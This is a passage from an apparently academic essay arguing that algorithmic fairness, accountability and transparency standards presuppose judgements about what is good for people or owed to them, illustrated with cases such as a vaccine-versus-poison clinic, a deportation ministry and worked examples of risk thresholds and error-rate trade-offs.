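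If the medicine is a single tablet that does nothing when split, and the patients' claims are equal, the hospital can't treat everyone equally and also cure someone. A lottery would give each patient the same chance but still cure only one of the three. On Broome's account, a lottery is fairer than simply giving the tablet to one patient, but less fair than giving it to nobody. Piller notes that children sometimes reason this way. Offered a lottery to decide the family's Sunday outing, they may prefer to stay at home rather than see a brother or sister win, and on Broome's theory staying at home would be fairer.

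Broome doesn't think the hospital should throw the tablet away. He holds that claims should be satisfied, and satisfied proportionally, but he doesn't count the first requirement as part of fairness. Fairness is one consideration among several, and the benefit of curing someone can outweigh it.

Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, criticises Broome for putting the satisfaction of claims outside fairness, and Wintein and Heilmann develop a theory of fairness with an absolute side as well as a comparative one. In their example, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. Broome's formula is satisfied if Romeo pays them 10 and 30, but also if he pays them 5 and 15 and keeps the rest. Wintein and Heilmann think that keeping the rest would be unfair, and that even paying Abram 10 leaves some unfairness to him, because he is still 10 short whatever happens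 to Benvolio.

This seems right as a report of how people use the word. Few creditors would call Romeo perfectly fair if he paid them both nothing. But both views of fairness need an account of what people owe one another. On Broome's view, Romeo has to know how his creditors' claims compare. The alternative needs more from that account, because he also has to know how much he owes each of them in full.

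### Levelling down

If an equal division can be perfectly fair when everybody gets nothing, we might wonder why anyone should care about this kind of fairness. Derek Parfit raised a similar worry in his lecture "Equality or Priority?" (1991). If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, however it comes about. So if some people are incurably blind, it would be in one way better to blind everybody else, even though this would help no one, a conclusion many people find absurd.

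Parfit described an alternative, the priority view, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. In his analogy, people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but not because other people are lower down. Likewise, we might have a stronger reason to help a blind woman because of how badly off she is, not because others can see. The priority view never counts levelling down as an improvement, but it still relies on a view of what makes a life go well, because it ranks people by how well off they are.

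Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin reply that levelling down improves things in one respect but makes them worse overall. This reply is coherent, and Broome treats the tablet in much the same way. But anyone who gives it needs other values, such as sight or health, to explain why nobody should level down for the sake of that improvement, so they can't be guided by comparative fairness alone.

Rubel and colleagues give two hypothetical cases that support the opposite view. SIMPLE COMPAS, a version of the risk tool with simplified numbers, wrongly flags as high risk about 13% of all Black defendants and 7% of all white defendants. EVEN COMPAS wrongly flags about 13% of each group, so it is worse for white defendants and no better for Black defendants. Yet they find SIMPLE COMPAS objectionable in a way that EVEN COMPAS isn't, and conclude that how a burden is distributed matters in its own right.

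But the two worlds differ in more than their error rates. In the world of SIMPLE COMPAS, the police stop and search Black citizens more often, and so charge them with more drug crimes, although Black and white citizens use drugs at similar rates. In the world of EVEN COMPAS, the police don't discriminate. Someone who prefers the second world may be objecting to the police rather than to the gap in error rates. A better test would be to imagine police who don't discriminate in both worlds and see whether the more equal tool still seemed preferable. I suspect far fewer people would prefer it.

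### Equality of what

In a 1979 lecture, Amartya Sen asked "Equality of What?", and egalitarians have struggled with the question ever since. People who disagree about equality usually each want to equalise something different. Libertarians want equal rights to liberty, and utilitarians want to give equal weight to everyone's welfare. Schwarzschild, in *Constitutional Law and Equality*, lists respect, legal rights, opportunities, property and happiness among the candidates, and adds that we could compare individuals or groups. Because people differ, equality in one of these usually produces inequality in another. Two people on the same income are not equally free to travel if one has to spend half of it on a wheelchair and taxis.

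Sen's question applies to the bank too. A loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal, yet a comparison of approval rates counts every approval as a benefit. The bank approved 10 people in Group 1 and 16 in Group 2 who would go on to default. To decide whether approval benefited or harmed those 26 people, the auditor needs some idea of what is good for them.

John Rawls's theory of "justice as fairness" might look like an exception. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it, their talents or their own idea of a good life. Writers often cite him to support the hope that we can agree on what is fair while disagreeing about what is good.

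But as Rubel and colleagues explain, people in Rawls's imagined position must have some basic motivation, or they couldn't prefer one society to another. Rawls therefore gives them a list of primary goods, which he thinks rational people want whatever else they want. The list includes rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls uses what he calls a "thin theory of the good" to explain why these things belong on it. He also needs the list to apply his principles. One of them allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, and nobody could identify that group without primary goods.

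In later work, Rawls presented primary goods as what free and equal citizens need, rather than what every rational person wants. The list then depends less on a view of the good and more on a view of what citizens owe one another, which is still the kind of view that the presupposition claim describes. But his example is a reason not to exaggerate the claim, since the list is short and people with very different religions and ambitions could accept most of it. The list alone doesn't determine how much income would make up for a loss of self-respect. Anyone who has to trade one for the other needs a ranking, and is then much closer to needing a theory of value.

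### Whether equality does work of its own

Westen's critics deny that equality is superfluous. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, applies Westen's method to the rules that were supposed to replace equality. A state might ban hanging the Governor in effigy and also ban hanging the Governor. The American constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but a court can't tell from those words which of the two acts counts as speech, since both express a political opinion and both harm the Governor's interests. The court has to ask whether each act is more like criticising the Governor in public or hanging one's spouse, which means looking for likenesses again. Burton concludes that if equality is empty then so are rules, and that we should keep both.

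This is a good reply to Westen, but it doesn't help someone who hopes to apply fairness without moral judgement, because the court still has to decide which similarities matter. Burton's argument does suggest that fairness is no more defective than other standards, since a regulator who added a list of forbidden uses to the FAT criteria would have to interpret that list with the same sort of judgement.

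In *Equality Revisited*, Peters agrees with Westen that "equals are entitled to equal treatment" is a tautology, but identifies another principle that isn't, which is that the way an official treats one person is itself a reason to treat another the same way. Suppose a clerk cancels a driver's parking fine by mistake. The rules give the next driver no claim to the same favour, but this principle gives her at least some reason to expect it. Equality would then add something that rights alone don't. The principle would still apply only to drivers in a similar position, and somebody has to decide what makes their positions similar.

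In defending equality, Waldron writes that during the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991, Israel gave gas masks to its citizens but not to people in the occupied West Bank and Gaza, and said there weren't enough to go round. Giving everyone the same number of masks would have meant giving out none. The government therefore needed a principle for deciding who should get masks first, and Waldron compares three: citizens first, rescue workers first, and the most vulnerable first.

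Waldron argues that a government should show equal concern for the interests of everyone it governs, and that this rules out putting citizens first, which offers noncitizens nothing. Putting rescue workers first takes account of everybody, since anyone might need rescuing. There is also a case for putting the most vulnerable first. If people with a sealed room have a 10% chance of harm in an attack and people without one have a 50% chance, giving masks to the second group brings their risk close to that of the first. Waldron admits that equal concern doesn't settle whether rescue workers or the most vulnerable should come first.

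So equality is more than rhetoric here, because it rules out one of the options. It does this because Waldron understands it as a claim about what a government owes people, and because he assumes they have an interest in not being gassed. Westen could reply that the word "equal" is redundant and that we should speak of a right to concern. Waldron accepts that this may be true, but thinks the word is useful against people who rank human beings by race or birth. Either way, the argument about the masks starts from a view of what people owe one another.

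### Unfairness as the denial of equal standing

Other philosophers think it is a mistake to treat fairness as mainly a matter of distribution. In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argues that egalitarians should aim for a society in which people relate to one another as equals. She imagines a State Equality Board that compensates people for bad luck and sends each a letter saying they are getting the money because they are untalented or ugly. The payments might make the distribution more equal, but the board treats the recipients as inferior by sending the letters. Deborah Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), similarly argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and that whether an act demeans people depends on what it expresses in its social setting and not only on its results.

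These accounts can explain complaints that the group metrics miss, such as Narayanan's objection that video-interview tools demean applicants. Someone could use this to answer the presupposition claim. If fairness already forbids demeaning people, perhaps we can apply it without a separate view of what is good or owed.

The difficulty is that we have to know what counts as demeaning. Sociologists can find out which practices people take as insults, but whether those people have a right to something better is not a factual question. A medieval lord might have agreed that his peasants had to bow to him but denied that this wronged them, because he thought they had no claim to equal standing. On the relational account, the practice did wrong them, but only because the account includes the view that they had such a claim.

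This dependence is easier to see in the food lottery. Every adult is on the register, including the officials, so the draw doesn't rank anyone below anyone else. If "demeaning" means treating someone as less than other people, it is hard to say whom the lottery demeans. If it means treating someone worse than any human being should be treated, the lottery demeans everyone it kills, but that definition relies on a noncomparative view of what we owe each person.

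Anderson and Hellman can object to an insult without knowing how much welfare each person has or how to rank one good against another. On their richer accounts, then, fairness doesn't always need a theory of the *good*. But it does need a view of the standing that people can demand from one another, so it still presupposes an account of what people are owed.

Rubel and colleagues reach a similar position by a different argument. A delicatessen that serves customers strictly in ticket order applies its rule impartially, but they think it is still unfair in substance to somebody who can't stand in the queue. They avoid using fairness as a starting point for judging algorithms because they think "fair" is often best understood as the conclusion of an argument. On that understanding, a company that calls its interview tool fair still has to say what it owes the applicants, which it can't work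 out from equal pass rates.

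## Accountability and transparency: where their standards come from

The company with the interview tool might stop calling it "fair" and instead cite its complaints office and public documentation. Accountability and transparency look easier to apply than fairness without moral judgement, since an auditor can check whether the complaints office exists and whether its staff answer letters. If either standard can be applied without a view of what is good or owed, then the claim that all three presuppose such a view is false.

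### An official who answers for everything

Consider again the official who has to explain to a ministry why he deported too few people. His orders are to deport 1,000 families a month. A program ranks families by how little trouble they are likely to cause, and he works down the list. In March he deports 940 and quietly spares 60 whose children are seriously ill. When a committee calls him in, he hands over his files and answers every question truthfully. The committee docks him a month's pay, and in April he deports all 1,000.

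The official is fully accountable. His case has all seven features that Novelli and colleagues list. The important ones here are who answers, to whom, by what standard and with what consequence.

Suppose the committee instead had to ask whether the official sent anyone into danger, and 200 of the 940 families he deported were in danger where he sent them. With the same official, committee, files and penalty, he would be in trouble over those 200 families instead of the 60 he spared. Nothing else in the arrangement favours one standard over the other.

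Novelli and colleagues note that the person or body that delegates a task typically sets the rules, while the forum applies them. In their examples, voters may judge a politician by ideology, a court applies legal rules, and an auditor may judge a public official by efficiency. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, concludes more generally that accountability mainly serves to check whether people comply with moral principles that somebody has already settled, and a theory of accountability can't supply those principles.

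Accountability adds to the harm in this case, because a careless ministry that kept no files would never have noticed the 60 families. Closer scrutiny can make an official crueller when the mandate he answers to is cruel.

Perhaps a forum can set its own standard. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who thinks accountability involves "formulating and applying normative standards" as well as establishing facts. After a few years of hearings, the committee might decide that nobody should deport a sick child. Its members would need a reason for that standard, and the fact that someone answers to them isn't a reason, since a committee with exactly the same powers could decide that deporting 1,000 families a month is too few.

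A more appealing reply is that the wrong people are asking the questions. Keyes and colleagues wanted systems to be answerable to the people subject to them, but the families have no seat on the committee. Lechterman describes a similar, real dispute about the World Bank. Political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane found the Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect.

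Using terms from Waldron, Lechterman distinguishes agent accountability from forensic accountability. An employee who answers to an employer under a contract is accountable as an agent. A noisy neighbour is accountable in the forensic sense because he has to answer for a wrong even if he never signed a contract. The official is fully accountable as the ministry's agent. The families' complaint is forensic, but it depends on whether he wronged them, which we can't judge without a view of what he owed them. Giving the families seats on the committee doesn't avoid this problem. If the rules let them ask only whether he followed the list, they will learn only that he did.

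Some writers on AI use "accountable" to mean that every feature of a system can be justified to everyone concerned. The official's program would fail that test, but only because this definition includes a theory of what counts as a justification.

Accountability is useful even when people disagree about morality. Lechterman thinks that formal mechanisms can still expose and discourage egregious wrongdoing. The ministry's files show that 200 families went into danger, and a journalist who obtained them could write the story without a theory of value. She would only need to believe, as most of her readers do, that it is wrong to do this to a family.

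Shared beliefs give less guidance on other questions. One of Lechterman's examples is whether an AI system may reproduce existing inequalities as long as it doesn't make them worse, or has to work against them. Another is whether to judge a system by its makers' intentions, by what it does or by its results. A lender might introduce a credit-scoring program to help more people borrow, and succeed, but still treat some applicants unfairly. A forum that has no answer to these questions has no definite standard to apply. If many standards compete, organisations can also pick the one that burdens them least.

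### What transparency enables

Turilli and Floridi make a similar case about transparency, which they call a "pro-ethical condition". Disclosure matters ethically when it affects some other principle. A new email notification discloses information, but this usually makes no moral difference. Accountability, safety and informed consent, however, all depend on information. When Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres in 2001, for example, drivers needed to know that the tyres were prone to blow out. Privacy and copyright restrict the flow of information, and transparency about the restrictions supports both principles.

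Disclosure can also work against the principles it could serve. Easier access to medical records may help research that saves lives, but it may also expose patients to fraud. And people may not understand what an organisation discloses. Lechterman mentions that when Reddit released code showing how its content moderation worked, prominent computer scientists couldn't agree on how to interpret it.

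Turilli and Floridi want organisations to disclose how they produced their information, including the ethical principles they followed. Without this, for example, readers of a company's accounts can't tell whether the accountants were honest. The ministry could meet even this demand by publishing the target, the ranking formula and a statement that it puts speed before safety. Readers would then know which principles the ministry follows, but they would need principles of their own to object.

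Hayes (2020), in *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations*, replies that transparency is an ethical principle. We still consider liberty a value even though people can use it to do terrible things. For Hayes, transparency is a subsidiary principle, derived from duties such as beneficence and justice, and it rests on the value of knowledge, which is good in itself. Other duties can outweigh the duty of transparency but never remove it. For example, a police force may have good reasons to keep the details of an algorithm from the public, but it should still open the algorithm to an expert agency with the power to investigate.

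Hayes is right that a value can sometimes do harm and still be a value. But the two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because both rely on other principles to decide what to disclose and to whom. Hayes says that our final duty is always to give appropriate information to the correct people. The ministry can't work out what is appropriate from the duty of transparency alone. It must also weigh its other duties, which requires many moral judgements. The ministry's frank statement does little to comfort the families, but it has some value if knowledge is good in itself.

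### Eight requirements and the poisoner

Legal philosophers have had a similar argument since the 1950s about whether good legal procedure has any moral worth of its own. It began when Hart defended a sharp separation between what the law is and what it ought to be. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, answered with a story about a selfish king who forgets his own commands, so he punishes people who obeyed them and rewards people who didn't. When he starts to keep track of his commands, he words them so carelessly that nobody can tell what he wants. Fuller argued that even this king must accept some discipline before he can create anything worth calling law, including bad law.

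Fuller later expanded this discipline into eight requirements, which he called the inner morality of law, in *The Morality of Law* (1964). *Leaving the Hart-Fuller Debate and Reclaiming Fuller* (Bennett, 2013) lists them. Laws should be general, public, clear, free from contradictions and not changed too often. They should apply to future conduct and not demand the impossible, and officials should follow them. Publicity and clarity are close to what people now ask of a transparent system, and accountability is one way to make officials follow the rules.

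Hart thought Fuller was wrong to use the word "morality" because he had confused acting effectively with acting morally. In *Fuller's Faith*, Cliteur (1999) quotes a 1965 review in which Hart points out that poisoning is also a purposeful activity with its own principles. One such principle is to choose a tasteless poison, but it would be odd to call this the morality of poisoning.

Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife. *Administrative Law's Virtues and Vices* (2018) explains that a knife must be sharp to be useful and a legal system must comply with the rule of law to be effective, but a thoroughly unjust system can also comply. On this view, the ministry's hearings and files simply make it better at deporting families.

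Cliteur defends Fuller's use of the word "morality" by distinguishing good activities from evil ones. There can be a morality of loving, because loving is good, but not of torture, however skilled the torturer is. Since governing people by rules is better than governing them by whim, Cliteur thinks the principles of governing well by rules deserve to be called moral. This argument may work for law, but it doesn't show that the FAT criteria are moral, because people apply them to systems with all sorts of purposes. We would have to know whether a system was doing something good before we could call its transparency part of a morality.

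### Why wicked governments avoid open rules

Fuller also argued from history that Hart had wrongly assumed Nazi law differed from English law only in its aims. In the summer of 1934, the Nazis killed more than seventy members of their own party, and Hitler's cabinet then passed a law that made the killings legal after the fact, without naming the dead. A secret enactment reportedly authorised the mass killings in the concentration camps. The courts were also ready to disregard any statute, including the Nazis' own, when it suited them.

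Fuller discusses the case of a German soldier who came home for a day in 1944 and told his wife that he disapproved of Hitler and was sorry that the recent assassination attempt had failed. She wanted to be rid of him and reported him. A military court sentenced him to death, although the authorities eventually sent him back to the front. At her own trial after the war, the wife cited two statutes to argue that she had only reported a crime. One carried the death penalty but applied only to public statements, a limit that Nazi courts generally ignored. The other covered some private remarks but carried only imprisonment, so the soldier could have read both without knowing that he was risking his life.

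Fuller didn't think it was a coincidence that such a government treated its own laws this way. Hart had suggested that judges in a society devoted to evil could fill gaps in the law with more evil, and could even discover what an evil rule implied. Fuller disagreed. He believed that "coherence and goodness have more affinity than coherence and evil", and that people who have to justify their decisions will generally make better ones. He admitted that this might seem naive. The ministry's mandate is a reason to doubt it, since an order to deport the families who will cause the least trouble is coherent.

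Cliteur cites more practical arguments from two later philosophers. Nigel Simmonds points out that a government can crush opposition more easily with secret directives and unpredictable officials than with open rules. John Finnis argues that the rule of law limits what an evil government can do. Hart's comparison with poisoning therefore has a weakness, because a tyrant often has reason to break Fuller's principles, whereas a poisoner always has reason to follow the principles of poisoning.

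So there is good reason to think that openness hinders some kinds of evil. This also gives regulators a practical reason to insist on transparency, since a company that won't let anyone test its hiring software may have something to hide. But openness doesn't always prevent evil. South Africa's apartheid governments wrote racial discrimination into published statutes. Bennett mentions David Dyzenhaus's work on how lawyers and judges there could use the principles of the rule of law to resist apartheid, and sometimes did, but apartheid still lasted for more than forty years.

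Fuller thought that openness restrains governments because people identify law with the most urgent demands of morality, so even the most perverted regimes hesitate to write cruelties into law. If so, publicity draws on moral views that people already have. A government that expects its public to be ashamed or angry will hesitate, but if most voters are pleased to see families deported, the ministry may want to publicize its monthly deportation figures.

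### Rules that treat people as agents

Another defence of open rules doesn't depend on their effects. In *The Morality of Law*, Fuller argued that anyone who governs people by rules is committed to the view that those people can understand rules, follow them and answer for their failures. Judging people by secret or retroactive laws is therefore an "affront to man's dignity as a responsible agent". Kristen Rundle's *Forms Liberate* (2012), the book that Bennett reviews, treats this link between the form of law and human agency as central to Fuller's thought.

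Suppose that a state imprisons for life anyone who marries outside their religion. In one version, the law is public and clear and applies only to future weddings. In another, it is secret, and couples learn about it when the police arrive. Both laws are terrible, but the secret one wrongs its victims in a further way, even if the same number of people go to prison, because they had no chance to take the law into account. Openness does something for the people subject to the law, whereas a poisoner's skill does nothing for the person he poisons. (Bennett thinks that Hart arguably never denied that following Fuller's principles has moral value, in which case they disagreed less than Fuller supposed.)

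This defence suits some automated systems better than others. Fuller's laws achieve their purpose when people act on them, as when a driver who knows the speed limit avoids a fine from an automatic camera. A lender uses a credit score to predict what applicants will do, not to give them a rule to follow, and some predictions become useless when applicants act on them. If a bank announces that people with a certain phone are less likely to default, applicants can buy that phone, and owning one will no longer predict much. Hayes accepts that the risk of evasion can be a reason to keep parts of an algorithm secret.

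The food lottery is an even worse fit, because everyone knows the rules but following them protects nobody from death. A defender of the FAT criteria could therefore say that the lottery fails to respect people as agents. This objection doesn't apply to the public version of the marriage law, since anyone who marries within their religion stays out of prison.

The argument from agency gives transparency a value of its own, which is more than Hart's comparison with poisoning or Raz's with a knife would suggest. But it assumes that people are responsible agents and that those in power owe them a chance to act as such. This is a view of what people are owed, so the argument supports the presupposition claim instead of refuting it.

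### What a government owes its citizens

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, base their defence on democracy. They first consider three reasons for public transparency that depend on its effects. Officials may behave better if they fear exposure, outsiders may spot faults, and people may make better choices about which technology to use. None of these reasons holds everywhere. The media are interested in only a few cases, a small group of experts may be enough to find the faults, and someone dealing with a tax office can't switch to another one.

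Loi and Spielkamp's remaining reason is that citizens of a democracy are entitled to hold public authorities to account, whether or not doing so improves anything. They imagine a company whose chief executive has sounder principles than anyone in the government. Her software follows her principles instead of the ones officials asked for, and the community is better off. Loi and Spielkamp call this a benign form of technocracy and object that the people are no longer governing themselves.

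Many readers will agree that something is wrong here, at least if the decisions are important. Loi and Spielkamp concede that others may not be persuaded, especially if the public has no interest in debating such systems or can't follow the debate. They think an auditor can ask questions on the public's behalf, so not every citizen has to read the code. The auditor needs a right to truthful answers, and a court or some other body must be able to impose sanctions.

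This argument is about public authorities, so it doesn't obviously apply to a private lender. It also leaves open who is entitled to an explanation. The families on the deportation list may have no vote, and if only citizens can demand an explanation, the ministry doesn't owe them one. Defending an entitlement for everyone subject to the government's power requires a view of what governments owe to people who aren't citizens.

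### A cruel law with every procedural virtue

Even if all these defences succeeded, the criteria would still not be sufficient. Suppose the marriage law passes by referendum after a long public debate. The text is clear, it applies to every religion alike, and couples have a year's notice. A published program checks the marriage register against the religious register, and officials answer to auditors and courts for every arrest. The state treats people as agents who can follow rules, and voters know exactly what their government is doing, but the state is still imprisoning people for life because of whom they married.

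Someone could try to add what is missing to the criteria. Raz (2018) did something similar in *The Law's Own Virtue*, where he revised his earlier view and argued that the rule of law requires government action to show an intention to protect and advance the interests of the governed. The food lottery would presumably fail this test, since it is hard to see whose interests it could be meant to serve. But a judge who applied the test would need some idea of what people's interests are.

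Even this richer requirement isn't sufficient. *Lost Virtue* (2018) quotes Raz as saying that honest mistakes about people's interests don't violate the rule of law. The voters who passed the marriage law may sincerely believe they are saving souls.

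## What the mathematics of fair classification takes as given

Researchers on fair classification avoid much of the argument about what "fair" means by defining fairness as a relation between numbers that anyone can check. Their proofs are sound, but the calculations start from quantities that somebody has to supply, such as how bad a mistake is. Several of these quantities are judgements about what is good or bad for people.

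### The same eight numbers for a vaccine and a poison

Suppose a clinic doesn't have enough flu vaccine for everyone in a town. It uses a program to predict who would catch flu without the vaccine, and calls those people in. The town has two groups of 1,000 people each.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would catch flu: injected / not injected | 320 / 80 | 160 / 40 |
| Would not catch flu: injected / not injected | 120 / 480 | 160 / 640 |
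| Share of everyone injected | 44% | 32% |
| Share injected among those who would catch flu | 80% | 80% |
| Share injected among those who would not | 20% | 20% |
| Share of the injected who would have caught flu | 73% | 50% |

The clinic satisfies equal error rates but not equal selection rates or equal predictive value. Suppose somebody replaces the vaccine with poison. The program still picks the same 760 people, so every figure in the table stays the same. But the poison kills all 760, whereas a vaccine that always worked would have saved 480 of them from flu.

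Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) call criteria of this kind "observational" in *Fairness and Machine Learning*. As in the loan example, anyone who has the eight counts in the table can check all three group metrics, but the counts don't include what the decisions do to people. Adding the rest of the clinic's data about each patient wouldn't help, because switching the vials doesn't change that data either.

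An auditor could ask for more information, such as how many patients were alive a week later, and she would notice the poison at once. But the metrics leave that information out, and she would also be relying on her belief that death is bad for people. Hardly anyone disputes that belief, but nobody could infer it from the clinic's records.

Courts already use similar scores for opposite purposes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that a high risk score can lead to a stricter penalty for a defendant in some places, while American federal courts have a score meant to direct help to people at high risk of reoffending. If a program gives high scores to one group more often, that group may have a complaint where the score leads to jail, and the other group may have one where it leads to help.

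### Naming the favourable outcome

One could reply that many metrics already specify which outcome is good. "Equality of opportunity", for example, requires that qualified people have the same chance of approval in each group, which makes sense only if approval is worth having. *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (2018) notes that most notions of unfairness in the literature can be expressed as comparisons of group benefits. To call the injection a benefit, someone must already have judged that it is a vaccine rather than a poison.

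This is true, but the label comes from a person and not from the data, so the presupposition claim still holds. The reply also does little to protect the people being poisoned. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, practitioners usually calculate one metric on a test set and compare it with a fixed cut-off, such as the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the group that gets the favourable outcome less often must get it at least 80% as often as the other group. If the syringes contain vaccine, the favourable outcome is an injection, the rates are 44% and 32%, and the clinic fails the audit with a ratio of 73%. If they contain poison, the favourable outcome is to be left alone, the rates are 56% and 68%, and the clinic passes with a ratio of 82%.

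Naming the favourable outcome also does not settle how much each decision matters to each person. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, address this by assigning a cost to the applicant for every combination of decision and true outcome. If every refusal has the same cost and no other outcome has one, requiring equal average costs across groups means requiring equal selection rates. If only refusing someone who would repay has a cost, the same requirement becomes a variant of equality of opportunity. The table below applies both sets of costs to the 200 applicants in the loan example, and adds a third in which a loan that ends in default also harms the borrower.

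| What counts as one unit of harm to an applicant | Average harm, Group 1 | Average harm, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any refusal | 50/100 = 0.50 | 68/100 = 0.68 |
| Refusing someone who would repay | 10/100 = 0.10 | 4/100 = 0.04 |
| Refusing someone who would repay, or lending to someone who would default | 20/100 = 0.20 | 20/100 = 0.20 |

If any refusal is a harm, the bank treats Group 2 worse. If only mistaken refusals are harms, it treats Group 1 worse, and if bad loans are harms too, it treats the groups equally. Research on what happens to people after they default would help to choose between these definitions of harm, but somebody would still have to compare a ruined credit record with a missed chance to buy a van for work.

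### Where a decision threshold comes from

Most classifiers estimate a probability, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the system acts. Suppose a court is deciding whether to detain a defendant who would commit a crime with probability $r$ if released. Detaining someone who would not have committed a crime is a false positive, with cost $c_{FP}$. Releasing someone who goes on to commit one is a false negative, with cost $c_{FN}$. We assume for now that correct decisions have zero cost.

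If the court detains the defendant, the expected cost is $(1-r)\,c_{FP}$. If it releases him, the expected cost is $r\,c_{FN}$. Detention is at least as good as release when

$$(1-r)\,c_{FP} \le r\,c_{FN}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad r \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

The court can estimate $r$ from the data, but the right-hand side depends only on how bad each mistake is. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), the best threshold depends only on the utility function. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%. If a wrongful detention is nine times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold rises to 90%.

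Now imagine 1,000 defendants whose risks the program estimates perfectly: 500 have a risk of 20%, 300 have a risk of 60%, and 200 have a risk of 80%.

| Cost of false positive : false negative | Threshold | Defendants detained |
|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 0 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 500 |
| 1 : 2.6 | 28% | 500 |
| 1 : 15 | 6% | 1,000 |

The bottom two ratios come from estimates, cited by Chouldechova, that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. The survey respondents who thought even short jail stays were very bad would presumably choose a ratio nearer the top. So depending on the ratio, the court could detain nobody, half the defendants or all of them, even if everyone accepted the same predictions.

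Engineers who never discuss how bad one kind of mistake is compared with the other still make a choice about it. Barocas and colleagues show that the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes acts whenever the probability is above one half, which is the right threshold if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In their lending example, they assume that a default costs the bank six times what it gains from a repaid loan, a ratio they admit is rather arbitrary. Under that assumption, the bank approves only people with at least a 6/7, or 86%, chance of repaying. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) observe in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that people sometimes choose a measure of loss because it is easy to compute with, which would be a poor reason when the choice affects how many people are jailed.

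The assumption that correct decisions are free is a value judgement too. Valdrighi and colleagues give a more general formula. Let $C_{dy}$ be the cost of decision $d$ when the true outcome is $y$, with 1 meaning detention and a crime, and 0 meaning release and no crime. The threshold is then

$$\frac{C_{10}-C_{00}}{(C_{01}-C_{11})+(C_{10}-C_{00})}$$

Suppose jail is equally bad for everyone the court detains, whether or not they would have committed a crime, so that $C_{10}=C_{11}=J$. If a crime does harm $K$ and releasing a harmless person does none, the formula reduces to $J/K$. When jail is as bad as the crime, the threshold is 100%, instead of the 50% it would be if we ignored the harm that jail does to people who would have offended. Some people will think this harm should count for less or not at all, even though these defendants haven't yet done anything.

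A legislature could write a threshold of 30% into law without doing this arithmetic, but anyone who defends it as the best trade-off has to defend a cost ratio of 3 to 7, because 30% minimises costs in the simple formula only at that ratio. They could also defend the threshold in some other way. Someone who thinks it is wrong to jail harmless people whatever crimes this prevents will not accept any finite $c_{FP}$, and as $c_{FP}$ grows, the threshold approaches 100%. Laufer and colleagues describe how modellers often treat such values as constraints, which a solution has to satisfy, instead of including them in the objective, the quantity being maximised. Whether a value belongs in the objective or the constraints depends on whether we are willing to trade it for something else.

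To set a threshold, the court therefore needs to know how bad a month in jail is compared with a burglary, and most people have no settled view on that. This takes more than telling a vaccine from a poison, which requires only the belief that death is bad. But the comparison is still a small piece of a theory of value, since it covers only two harms.

Giving up the parity metrics doesn't remove the need for such a comparison. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that it is often better to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. This treats similarly risky people similarly, but they note that somebody must first choose an acceptable level of risk. People who keep the metrics need thresholds too. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves that even under three common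 fairness constraints, a threshold rule gives the best immediate results, although the threshold may have to differ between groups.

### Why a court cannot satisfy every metric

The loan example showed that one set of decisions can be fair by one metric and unfair by two others. Chouldechova uses an identity that connects four quantities to explain why this happens. The base rate $p$ is the share of a group who will reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who don't reoffend whom it wrongly flags.

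In a group of $n$ people, $pn$ reoffend and the program flags $(1-\text{FNR})\,pn$ of them. For every person it flags correctly, it flags $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ people by mistake. Multiplying these gives the number of people it wrongly flags, and dividing by the $(1-p)n$ people who don't reoffend gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

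If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the program never flags anyone by mistake or catches no reoffenders. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3, a base rate of 0.5 gives a false positive rate of about 0.47, while a base rate of 0.3 gives 0.20. If Group 1 has 600 people and the higher base rate, and Group 2 has 1,000 people and the lower one, then 300 people in each group reoffend. In each group, the program catches 210 of them and wrongly flags 140 other people. The false positive rates differ because those 140 are out of 300 people who don't reoffend in Group 1, but out of 700 in Group 2.

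| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend: flagged / missed | 210 / 90 | 210 / 90 |
| Will not reoffend: flagged / not flagged | 140 / 160 | 140 / 560 |
| Base rate | 300 of 600 = 50% | 300 of 1,000 = 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 210 of 350 = 60% | 210 of 350 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 90 of 300 = 30% | 90 of 300 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 140 of 300 = 47% | 140 of 700 = 20% |

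The program makes the same number of mistakes of each kind in both groups. But the 140 people it wrongly flags in each group are 140 of the 300 harmless people in Group 1 and 140 of the 700 in Group 2.

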